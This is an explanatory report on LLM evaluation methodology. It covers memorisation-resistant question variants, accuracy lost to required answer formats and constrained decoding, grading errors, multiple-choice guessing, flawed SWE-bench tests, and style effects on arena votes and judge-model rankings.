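Evaluators can also change a familiar question so that a remembered answer is wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the fixed questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with many controlled variants. Memorising the original answers does not help a model on the variants, although a memorised method may still work.

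Wang and colleagues made a similar change to MathQA and SciQ and tested six models. They removed the correct option and made "none of the above" the right answer. A model that works out the answer should choose "none of the above", because no other option matches. On SciQ, accuracy fell sharply for every model, whereas adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference. On MathQA, writing out steps reduced the drop for some models, including Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3, but Llama 3.1 still lost many points.

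Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that models match options instead of deriving answers. But a bias against choosing "none of the above" would produce the same pattern, because it would lower a model's score only on questions where that option was correct. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester could first ask each question without options. If the model answers correctly and then picks a wrong option over "none of the above", it failed at choosing an option rather than at working out the answer.

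### Methods are knowledge too

Even a puzzle that contains all its facts requires something the model has learned. Following the ant requires knowledge of what the moves mean and how to track a position. Knowledge and reasoning overlap more in science, because the gas law is both a fact about gases and a procedure for finding a pressure. One of the ingredients printed by Li and colleagues is a rule for converting a smaller unit into a larger one by dividing, so supplying it as a fact also supplies a step of the solution.

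Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and when to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. They trace the idea to John Locke, who described the mind as bringing in intermediate ideas when it can't compare two ideas directly. Whether a question requires such a search depends on what the model has seen before. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to search for a way to solve the fourth, but after 10,000 it may complete the next one as a familiar pattern.

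If that is right, no classifier can label a question once and for all as reasoning or recall, because the same question can test reasoning in one model and recall in another, and more training can change which it tests. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to check that a model's intermediate steps are valid and reflect how it reached its answer. Reading the steps may not distinguish reasoning from recall, though, because a model that has memorized a method can write the same steps as one that has just worked it out.

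A tester can still separate reasoning from recall relative to a stated list of the facts and rules given to the model. For the potassium chlorate problem, the list might include the balanced equation, the atomic weights and the rule for converting grams into moles. The tester could then lengthen the chain by adding reactions whose equations are also on the list. If accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, the model is having trouble selecting, combining or keeping track of the steps, since it has been given every fact and rule it needs. That test wouldn't show whether the model could have found the conversion rule by itself, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model for research.

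## How much does the format of questions and answers change a score?

A model that has every fact and rule needed for the potassium chlorate problem can still lose the point because of the answer format. If the test requires a filled-in JSON template, the model may skip steps that it would have written out in ordinary prose, and get 0.4 moles instead of 0.6. The model may also find the right amount but write it as "three fifths of a mole", which a program that checks for "0.6" marks as wrong. A better scorer would accept that answer, but the skipped steps will cause errors in any product that uses the same template.

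### What it costs to ask for a format

*Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON and XML. But the effect depended on the task. JSON raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on DDXPlus, a set of medical cases to classify, and Tam and colleagues suspected that this was because the format limited the possible answers. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the main finding on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. According to the blog post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, the rebuttal showed that poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a model to extract the answers explained most of the loss for one Llama model. The blogger still held that structured output can lower performance.

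Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the loss on newer models. They define it as

$$\text{format tax} = \text{performance}_{\text{free-form}} - \text{performance}_{\text{format-constrained}}$$

so a positive tax means that the format lowered the score. They also separate the cost of asking for a format from the cost of enforcing it. Software can enforce a format through constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose a model would begin its reply with "The" with a probability of 0.80, "7" with 0.15 and "6" with 0.05. If the format allows only a digit, the chances become 0.75 for "7" and 0.25 for "6", and the model has to choose a number before it has written a single step.

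The study covered ten models, four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) and four tasks: 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments. Six of the models were open-weight, which means that anyone can download their parameters. The templates for the reasoning tasks were short, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. If a reply broke the format, the researchers still looked for its answer, because they wanted to measure the reasoning and not the compliance. These are the average changes on the three reasoning tasks, in percentage points:

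| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
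| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Lee and colleagues compared scores with and without enforcement for each combination of open-weight model, reasoning task and format. Of the 144 comparisons, 72 showed significant losses and four showed significant gains. At the 5% level they used, chance alone would produce about seven significant results, so the four gains may be due to chance, but there are far too many losses for chance to explain. Forty of the losses were on MATH-500, 26 on the logic puzzles and only six on GPQA, which has fewer questions, making a loss harder to detect.

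In a direct comparison using the same prompts, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues conclude that better decoding software can recover only a small part of the loss. Three of the four commercial models lost nothing when asked for a format, so structured answers don't inherently lower scores. GPT-5.4 nano scored badly when the decoding software enforced any format other than JSON. With XML, its MATH-500 score fell by 59.4 points, partly because it often filled the answer field with a remark about how to proceed.

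Some answers changed for reasons other than the format. About 24% of the open-weight models' correct free-form answers became wrong when the researchers asked for a format. But overall accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%, so answers to roughly 11% of all questions must have changed from wrong to right. The models answered each question once per condition at a temperature of 1, so a second free-form run would also have changed some answers. The net loss is therefore better evidence that asking for a format lowers accuracy than the number of changed answers is.

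### Answering first and formatting afterwards

Most of the loss disappears if the model answers first and formats its answer afterwards. Lee and colleagues asked the question in ordinary prose, then had the model convert its answer in a second call. Compared with direct formatting, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Tam and colleagues had also found that converted answers scored almost the same as free-form ones. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) combine the two stages in a single reply. Their software lets the model reason freely until it produces a certain token, then enforces the format.

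Some of this improvement must have another cause. On GPQA, the two-call method beat the free-form score by about 7 points for Qwen3 8B and 8 points for OLMo 3.1 32B. Removing the loss caused by a required format can only bring a model back up to its free-form score. Perhaps the second call also let the models correct a mistake, or choose an option when their first reply hadn't settled on one.

Hidden reasoning before the visible answer also helped, with significant improvements in 43 comparisons and losses in 11. The evidence is clearest on MATH-500, where thinking raised Qwen3 32B's free-form score from 84.4% to 93.7% and its formatted answers did about equally well. But thinking lowered the OLMo models' free-form scores. OLMo 3 7B fell from 43.3% to 31.8% on GPQA and from 69.3% to 51.7% on the logic puzzles, possibly because it ran into the limit of 8,192 tokens per reply. When the free-form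 score is this low, a small gap between it and the formatted score doesn't show that thinking solved the problem.

### Why Claude Haiku lost 36 points in another study

Lee and colleagues found no format-related loss of accuracy for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Fan (2026) reports in *Capacity, Not Format* that JSON lowered the same model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 88.7% to 52.5%. Both studies drew their problems from the same collection, but Fan used only 100, all from the hardest level.

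The templates differed much more. Fan's main template is 1,774 characters long. It asks the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit, describe common mistakes, check each step and suggest another method of verification, and only then to give the answer. Fan also limited replies to 2,048 tokens. Raising the limit removed most of the loss:

| Haiku's answers | Token limit | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
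|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| Long JSON template | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| Long JSON template | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| Long JSON template | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

Because the answer is the last field, a reply that hits the length limit is usually cut off before giving it, and the scoring program uses the last number in the text instead. Of the 49 replies that were cut off, 45 were wrong. Haiku answered about 53 of the 100 problems correctly, so only about two of its 51 complete replies were wrong. Fan examined 35 problems that Haiku solved in free form but not with the template, and classified 20 as omitted reasoning, suggesting that the model had stopped reasoning early to fill in the fields. But almost all of the wrong replies were cut off, so Haiku may instead have had no room to write the missing steps.

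A gap of 4.7 points remained at the highest token limit, but JSON may not be the cause. As a control, Fan asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, and Haiku scored 80.7%, lower than the 84.0% it scored with the template and a higher token limit. The long instructions could therefore account for the whole remaining gap, unless the prose answers also ran out of tokens. Running the control again with 8,192 tokens would show whether they did. With a short template like Lee and colleagues', Haiku scored 90.3% in Fan's test, compared with 86.0% in free form. In both studies, then, a short template did not lower Haiku's score.

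GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for Fan's case. Its score fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with the long template, although the limit cut off none of its replies and a higher limit made almost no difference. The prose control accounts for less than a third of the loss, but the template's length can't fully explain it either. The model scored 58.3% with a 117-character template that had one field for reasoning, which was close to its free-form score in that batch. It scored 47.1% with a 177-character template that required it to break its solution into steps and give a number as the result of each. The result of a step in algebra is often an equation, so this template may have been a poor fit for the problems. Fan acknowledges that the templates differ in length, number of fields and nesting at the same time.

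Templates with no place for reasoning can lower scores even more. When Fan asked for a JSON object containing only the answer, GPT-4o's score fell from 56.3% to 17.0%, and adding a reasoning field raised it to 58.7%. Haiku scored 89.7% with the answer-only template, so either it could solve these problems without written steps or it wrote them despite the instruction. GPT-4o-mini scored only 10% when the software forced it to submit its answer as a function call (a structured message to another program), because in practice it wrote no reasoning first.

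### Can spare capacity predict the loss?

Fan's explanation is that a model with spare capacity can handle the template and the problem together, while a model near its limit can't. To test this, one has to measure spare capacity before seeing how much accuracy the model loses with the template. Fan first defines capability as free-form accuracy on the hard mathematics problems. By that measure Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 89.3%, is almost level with Haiku, at 88.7%. But Sonnet lost 0.6 points with the long template and Haiku lost 36.2. Fan infers from this that the two models differ in spare capacity, which is circular because the difference in capacity is supposed to explain the difference in loss.

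Two other measures in the study don't depend on the loss. One is the number of tokens a model needs in free form. On problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. This helps predict which of them will run out of room, but it may reflect a habit of writing at length, which is closer to style than to ability. The other measure is a model's free-form accuracy on the remaining hard benchmarks. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, its rank correlation with the change in score was 0.50 (*p* = 0.047). But all 16 come from only four models, and the two GPT-4o models had both the lower accuracy and most of the large losses, so any other difference between them and the two Claude models could produce the same correlation.

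High free-form accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model can handle a required format. In Lee and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, OLMo 3 7B scored 90.5% in free form but lost 6.3 points when asked for JSON, while Haiku scored 91.8% and gained 1.1 points. OLMo's result is an exception to Fan's advice that structured output is safe when a model scores above 90% without it. Training on structured answers might explain the difference between the two models, but the study doesn't compare their developers' training.

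Fan's results for Sonnet are also unstable. Sonnet originally scored 93% with the long template, but later runs gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the commercial service, because the scores for the other templates stayed the same, and keeps the original figure. If the later runs are right, the model with the most spare capacity in the study also lost about 30 points. Fan's evidence that format lowers the scores of stronger models is weak as well. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.092).

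### When the scorer misses a right answer

Part of an apparent format tax can come from the scoring program. Lee and colleagues first graded MATH-500 with a program that extracted each answer and compared it with the reference by fixed rules. It rejected "10%" where the reference was "10", and "864" where the reference was "864 in²". They then used a model to judge whether each answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference, and the average tax fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

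Their published counts for all ten models, without constrained decoding, make it possible to work out the effect on each format:

| Format | Accuracy by rules | Accuracy by judge | Tax by rules | Tax by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 80.3% | 83.5% | – | – |
| JSON | 74.4% | 78.7% | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| XML | 74.8% | 79.5% | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Markdown | 71.9% | 82.3% | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| LaTeX | 73.9% | 79.6% | 6.4 | 3.9 |

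Markdown lowers scores more than any other format when the program grades the answers, and less than any other when the judge does. From the program's grades alone, the researchers would have concluded that Markdown harmed mathematical reasoning most, when the main problem was that the program couldn't read the answers. The judge rejected an answer that the program had accepted in only about 0.1% of cases, so nearly all the disagreements were over answers that the program rejected and the judge accepted.

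On the writing assignments, the researchers checked for a similar problem by removing the LaTeX markup before a judge graded the text. For Qwen3 8B, this reduced the loss in judged quality from 13.7 points to 10.1. About a quarter of the measured loss therefore came from the markup, but the model's writing still got worse by the judge's standards.

A product may reject replies that these graders accept. With constrained decoding, 96.2% of the open-weight models' JSON replies were valid, compared with 65.0% without it. When a grader accepted answers in any form, accuracy was slightly higher without constrained decoding, at 56.4% against 54.3%. If a program can use only valid JSON, and validity is unrelated to correctness, it would receive a usable correct answer about 37% of the time without constrained decoding and 52% with it. Constrained decoding is therefore the better choice for such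 a program, although leaving it off is better for comparing the models' reasoning.

### Does a list of names reveal knowledge or help with guessing?

Names cause even more trouble than numbers because most things have several. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, cite a test of legal knowledge in which Mistral 7B scored 7.8% with exact matching and 60.1% with rules that accepted variants. These are F1 scores, which combine the precision and coverage of the model's answers:

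$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

Writing such rules takes a lot of work, and loose matching can accept wrong answers. One of the paper's questions is who owns a Paris Metro station. The reference answer is the operator's abbreviation, RATP, followed by its full name. The wrong answer "Paris" resembles that string more closely than the correct answer "RATP Group".

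El Hamdani and colleagues restricted the answers a model could produce. Their benchmark, YAGO-QA, has 19,137 questions drawn from YAGO, a database of facts. For each question, the software collects everything the database lists as an answer to that type of question, such as all the materials or all the languages, and lets the model produce only those names. Llama 3.1 70B scored 32.3% with ordinary decoding and 46.0% when restricted to those names. The researchers conclude that standard tests underestimate what models know.

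Besides standardising the wording, the list can change which answer the model gives. In one example, when asked for the language of an Indian television series, the model answers "Punjabi" in free form and "Hindi", the correct answer, with the list. The list also excludes every answer of the wrong type, which helps a model that has only a vague idea. In a second dataset, the score for singers' voice types rose from 0% to 45.3% with the list. A score of zero suggests that the scorer wasn't recognising correct answers, but there are only a few common voice types, so the list must also have made guessing easier.

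A further experiment by El Hamdani and colleagues shows how much the narrowing matters. They replaced the short lists with a single list of about 3.6 million names, which prescribes the wording but says little about what type of answer is needed:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Any name on the long list | Names of the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 29.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.3% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

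With the long list, the larger model keeps only 3.5 of the 13.7 points it gained, so most of its gain came from narrowing the choice. The smaller model keeps 8.3 of its 12.2 points. Completely blind guessing can't explain much, because always giving the most common answer to each type of question scores only 5.1%. To find out how many answers failed on wording alone, a tester could have a judge match the original free answers to the references.

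### Choosing an answer and writing one

A multiple-choice question narrows the choice much further. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

so a model that knows 40% of the answers will score 55%. A tester can reverse the formula to correct for guessing, but this works only if the model either knows the answer or has no idea. A model that can rule out two of the options will guess right half the time.

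The options can also change which ability the question tests. A model asked without options for the whole number that gives 222 when added to its cube needs a way to search for it. If the options are 4, 5, 6 and 7, it only has to check them to find that 6³ + 6 = 222. Calderon and colleagues' reverse questions have the same problem when they come with options. A tester who wants to know whether people can rely on a model's unaided answers therefore needs questions without options.

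Giving a model answer options doesn't always raise its score. SmolLM3 3B got 22.9% on the four-option GPQA questions when it answered in free form, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its average rose by 5.1 points with enforced JSON. Lee and colleagues attribute such gains to restricting the output to valid options, not to better reasoning.

Asking a model to judge each option separately makes guessing harder. A model that picks a random non-empty subset of four options has a 1 in 15 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 4 when it picks a single option. *PertEval* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) made this change to questions from four MMLU subjects. GPT-4 Turbo lost 2.1 points and Llama 3 8B lost 29.2, while GLM-3 Turbo gained 5.2. The new version also requires more of a model, because one that finds two options plausible can no longer just choose the likelier of them.

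The same answer template can raise a model's score in one subject and lower it in another. With Fan's JSON template, which required the model to analyse the options one by one, Haiku's MMLU-Pro score rose by 15 points in law and fell by 13 in physics, where solving a problem usually takes a sequence of steps. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 questions, so the size of each change is uncertain.

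### Small changes in the prompt

Some models' scores shift with format changes that a person would hardly notice. In *PertEval*, putting a closing bracket after each option letter lowered Mistral 7B's score by 27.9 points and GPT-4 Turbo's by 1.4, but raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's by 1.3. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by 11.2 points when the options came before the question, and by 6.6 when the questions were reworded. *PertEval* reworded the questions partly to stop models from recognising ones they had seen in training, so some of the 6.6-point drop may come from memorised answers rather than sensitivity to wording.

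Li, Hu and colleagues also combined all the changes and gave credit for a question only if the model answered both the original and the altered version correctly. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 81.3% to 55.5%, and they conclude that the original test had overestimated its knowledge by 25.8 points. As with WikiProfile, some of this gap comes from requiring two correct answers. A model that scored 81.3% on each version, and whose errors were independent, would get both right 66% of the time.

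Those models are now old, but large effects also appear in Lee and colleagues' results from 2026. They asked for the same format with three different prompts, without constrained decoding. These are two models' scores on MATH-500 when the prompt asked for XML:

| What the prompt contained | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No format request | 71.7% | 84.4% |
| Description of the format | 70.3% | 78.0% |
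| Worked examples | 26.8% | 78.5% |
| Description and worked examples | 75.4% | 77.1% |

With one prompt, XML appears to destroy Nemotron's ability to do mathematics, and with another it appears to help slightly. The published average for these three prompts, a loss of 14.2 points, describes none of them well. Qwen loses nearly the same amount with every prompt, so its loss probably comes from the format. A tester who tried only one prompt could not have told these two cases apart.

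### Tests that reject working code

Programming benchmarks seem to avoid such problems, because they run a model's code instead of comparing its wording with a reference. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes one of the best known, which Epoch AI now labels "Flawed". The benchmark has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix for each problem, and the benchmark runs a set of tests on it.

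OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped relying on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject working solutions. According to Whale Alert's summary, *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that required particular function names the prompt didn't mention, and 18.8% had tests that checked for unrelated features.

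A required function name is a matter of format, and a model can't follow a format it hasn't been given. The faulty tasks make up at least 16.4% of the benchmark (59.4% of 27.6%). A model that wrote working code for every task would therefore score about 84%, unless some of its code happened to meet the hidden requirements. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress in programming. A model could still score higher if it had memorized the names from the original solutions during training, and OpenAI found evidence that leading models had trained on some of those solutions. Near the top of the scale, scores may therefore depend more on recall than on programming ability.

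OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but its 2026 audit of that benchmark also found tests that reject correct solutions. METR has found the opposite error. Project maintainers would not accept many of the solutions that pass the tests. These errors can make a benchmark score too low or too high, and they need not cancel out.

A maintainer's refusal to accept a model's code can be evidence about capability or about style. If a fix breaks something that the tests don't cover, the model has failed at the task. If the code works but ignores the project's naming conventions, the model may only need to know what they are. Giving it the conventions and asking for a revision would help show which problem it has, and a human contributor would normally get the same chance.

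## Do voters and judges reward what an answer says or how it looks?

People can give credit for an answer like "three fifths of a mole" that a grading program can't read, but they may also prefer an answer for its headings, length or friendly tone. This is a particular problem for arenas, which are websites where a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The best known started as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

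### How votes become ratings

Arena's *FAQ* says that the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each model a strength, *β*, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

That difference equals the log-odds of a win. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the log-odds are 0.405. If B also wins 60% of its votes against C, the model predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 points.

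Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control in 2024. It adds the measured differences in style between the two answers to the regression:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f$$

Here Δ<sub>f</sub> is the difference between the answers on feature *f*, and *γ*<sub>f</sub> is that feature's weight in the regression. The first version used length, headers, bold text and lists. It divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 as a small one (0.02).

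The regression can estimate the weight for length because the same model's answers vary in length. If A does better against B when A's answer is unusually long, length gets a positive weight. The regression also applies that weight to A's usual length, and the rest of A's lead becomes its adjusted strength.

Suppose that A wins 60% of its votes against B, which is log-odds of 0.405, and that length accounts for 0.25 of that. Subtracting the length effect leaves 0.155, an adjusted win rate of 54%. But if half of the length effect comes from completeness, because A's extra sentences contain warnings that B leaves out, we should subtract only 0.125, which leaves 0.280 and a win rate of 57%. The votes and lengths are the same in both cases, so we can't determine from them which figure is right.

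### Distortion or part of the answer?

The two figures correspond to two roles length can play, confounder and mediator. A confounder is an outside factor that distorts a comparison. If one hospital's patients are younger than another's, they may recover better for that reason alone, so it is fairer to compare patients of the same age. A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would make a good drug look useless.

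Length is a confounder if a developer has trained a model to write long replies and voters like long replies whatever they contain. It is a mediator if the model writes more because it identifies and explains a dangerous drug interaction. Adjusting for length removes a distortion in the first case, but in the second it removes credit for part of the model's ability. Both cases can occur in a single answer that contains courtesies and useful warnings. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a written chain of thought can make an answer both longer and better.

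An answer's position on the screen is easier to correct for than its length. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site found in May 2026 that voters in one type of battle favoured the model on the left, and it added a term to the regression to correct for this. Being on the left doesn't make an answer better, so the whole effect can be removed without losing anything of value, which isn't true of length.

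### What style control did to the rankings

In the first adjusted ranking, published in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on hard prompts. Length mattered much more than any layout feature.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the style features in its analysis. Length had a weight of 0.238, while headers, lists and bold text had weights of 0.029 or less. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but content may explain some of this. LMArena's example of a negative tone is a reply to a puzzle in which Sally has three brothers, who each have two sisters. The reply begins by correcting the user, then says that Sally has seven sisters. The right number is one, so a voter could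 reject the reply for its wrong answer rather than its tone.

Arena still uses style control, but in August 2025 it made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search, because style seemed to affect votes differently there. Other arenas have also adopted style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, layout and how long an answer takes to load.

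### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), it fell to fifth with style control. Meta acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version", not the standard model. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". The standard version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

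Style control moved the experimental version by three places, while the standard version ranked 30 places lower. Differences in rank can exaggerate differences in quality, because neighbouring models often have close scores. Even so, the gap suggests that the experimental version kept most of its advantage after style control. Some of that advantage may have come from style that the original features didn't measure, and LMArena lists the model among those that dropped when it also controlled for emoji and tone. Meta's customisation may also have improved the content of the answers. The rankings don't show how much each contributed, but anyone who chose the standard version because of the second-place ranking got a different model from the one voters had liked.

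Arena has since tightened its rules for models that appear on the leaderboard before their release. Under the April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the developer must confirm in writing that such a model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if this turns out to be false. Developers may still test several variants privately and choose which to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) had criticised undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores, though LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the paper's claims.

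Picking the highest-scoring of several variants can raise a score through luck alone. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points, so the top scorer among ten equally good variants will on average be rated about 17 points too high. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after release, which reduces the effect of luck. New votes won't remove an advantage in style, because the developer has picked the variant whose style voters prefer.

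### Bold text in 137,000 French votes

The most detailed recent analysis is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which covers 137,113 votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It measures only what each model had written by the time the user voted. The table shows how the odds of winning change when one answer has more of a feature than the other by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in these comparisons. All three columns adjust for which models wrote the answers.

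| Feature | Measured alone | With the other layout features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

These percentages are changes in odds, which are larger than the matching changes in win rate. For two evenly matched models, 19% higher odds would raise a 50% win rate to 54.3%, and 11% higher odds would raise it to 52.6%. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, but the smaller sample doesn't explain the fall for bold text, because the figure for those same votes was 20.4% before the researchers added length and language.

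Bold text, lists and length tend to occur together, so the regression divides a shared effect among them, and the result for any one feature depends on which others are included. Variety of vocabulary, which the researchers measured within stretches of 50 words, is almost unrelated to length. It may reflect good writing, but technical terms also raise it, so it may partly measure content.

With all the features included, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten places or more. GPT-OSS 120B, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's live leaderboard has its own style control. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

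Many people would find the adjusted order more plausible only because they already expect GPT-5.3 to be the better model. For independent evidence, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with tests that don't use votes. If style merely hid differences in capability, adjusting for it should bring the arena ranking closer to those tests. Across the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation with the index was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for layout and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. Adjusting for layout slightly lowered the correlation with all seven tests, but every difference was small enough to be due to chance.

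This result doesn't show that the raw ranking is better either. Several of the models that moved most, including GPT-5.3, were missing from the comparison with the index. A benchmark of science questions also leaves out much of what people want from a chat assistant, so a ranking that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. But the result is evidence against treating an adjusted rating as a measure of capability. Better models may also organise their answers better, which could explain the result. Models that used more formatting had higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60), although those ratings come from the same votes.

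### What a randomised test could settle

Neither arena changed the style of an answer while keeping its content the same. A tester could do this by removing the bold text and headings from an answer and randomly assigning voters to see either the original or the plain version. Any difference in win rate beyond chance would then come from the layout. A regression on existing votes can't guarantee that it isolates the effect of layout, because an answer with more headings may also cover more points, including some that nobody has measured.

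Length is harder to change because removing words can remove content. An editor would have to cut courtesies and repetition from A's answers while keeping every claim. If A's win rate against B then fell from 60% to 57%, the padding would account for about 0.125 of A's log-odds of winning. That is half of the 0.25 length effect in the worked example, and the other half would come from what the extra sentences said.

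Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they wanted to run randomised trials on length and layout, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommended in 2026 that arenas do so. In the French data, after controlling for all the other features, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. Perhaps voters rely less on layout once they have seen more of a model's work. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the difference may come from the users or their questions. Randomised trials could test whether removing layout makes less difference in longer conversations, as it should if layout matters less there.

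### Model judges

This kind of experiment is much easier with a model judge, because a tester can give it the same answer in two layouts as often as necessary. Lee and colleagues came close to this in their writing test, where the judge gave one model's text higher marks after the LaTeX markup was removed. French voters, by contrast, tended to choose answers with more markup. One reason may be that people on a website usually see the finished layout, while a model judge reads the raw symbols.

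The same method would work for confidence. A tester could add "I think" to half the answers to the paracetamol question and see whether the judge's grades change. A lower grade wouldn't necessarily show bias, since needless doubt about a well-established limit makes an answer less useful. The tester would also need to include some wrong answers, because a judge that grades the wrong answer "twelve" above "twelve, I think" is rewarding confidence in an error.

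Carro and colleagues warn that judges also tend to favour answers from their own family of models. The cause could be a familiar style, but a judge may also miss mistakes it would make itself. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style would remove only the first cause.

Dubois and colleagues developed a regression that corrects for answer length in AlpacaEval, an automatic test that uses a model as the judge. Li and colleagues later adapted the method to human votes. In both settings, a judge may prefer a longer answer because it is more complete, so the correction can remove a preference for content along with a preference for length.

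A judge can also check an answer's claims one at a time. Since July 2026, Arena has offered an optional ranking that gives this method a weight of 25% and votes a weight of 75%. Software extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that each one is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins. Headings and bold text should have little influence, because the agents check each claim separately. Arena checked more than 2 million claims and found only a weak link between how much people liked a model and how accurate it was.

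Because the measure averages over claims, it doesn't favor short or long answers. About 87% of the claims in Arena's text battles were true. If each claim independently had that chance of being true, an answer with five claims would be free of errors 50% of the time and one with ten claims 25% of the time, but both would have the same average. An answer with no checkable claims scores the same as a truthful one and higher than a false one, so a model gains from being informative only through the votes.

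Other automatic rankings may reproduce the voters' tastes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site also began ranking models in July 2026 with reward models (networks that score answers) based on millions of user preferences. If voters favour bold text, a network trained to predict their votes will tend to give it higher scores, whether or not the voters have a good reason for favouring it.

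### When clarity is part of the answer

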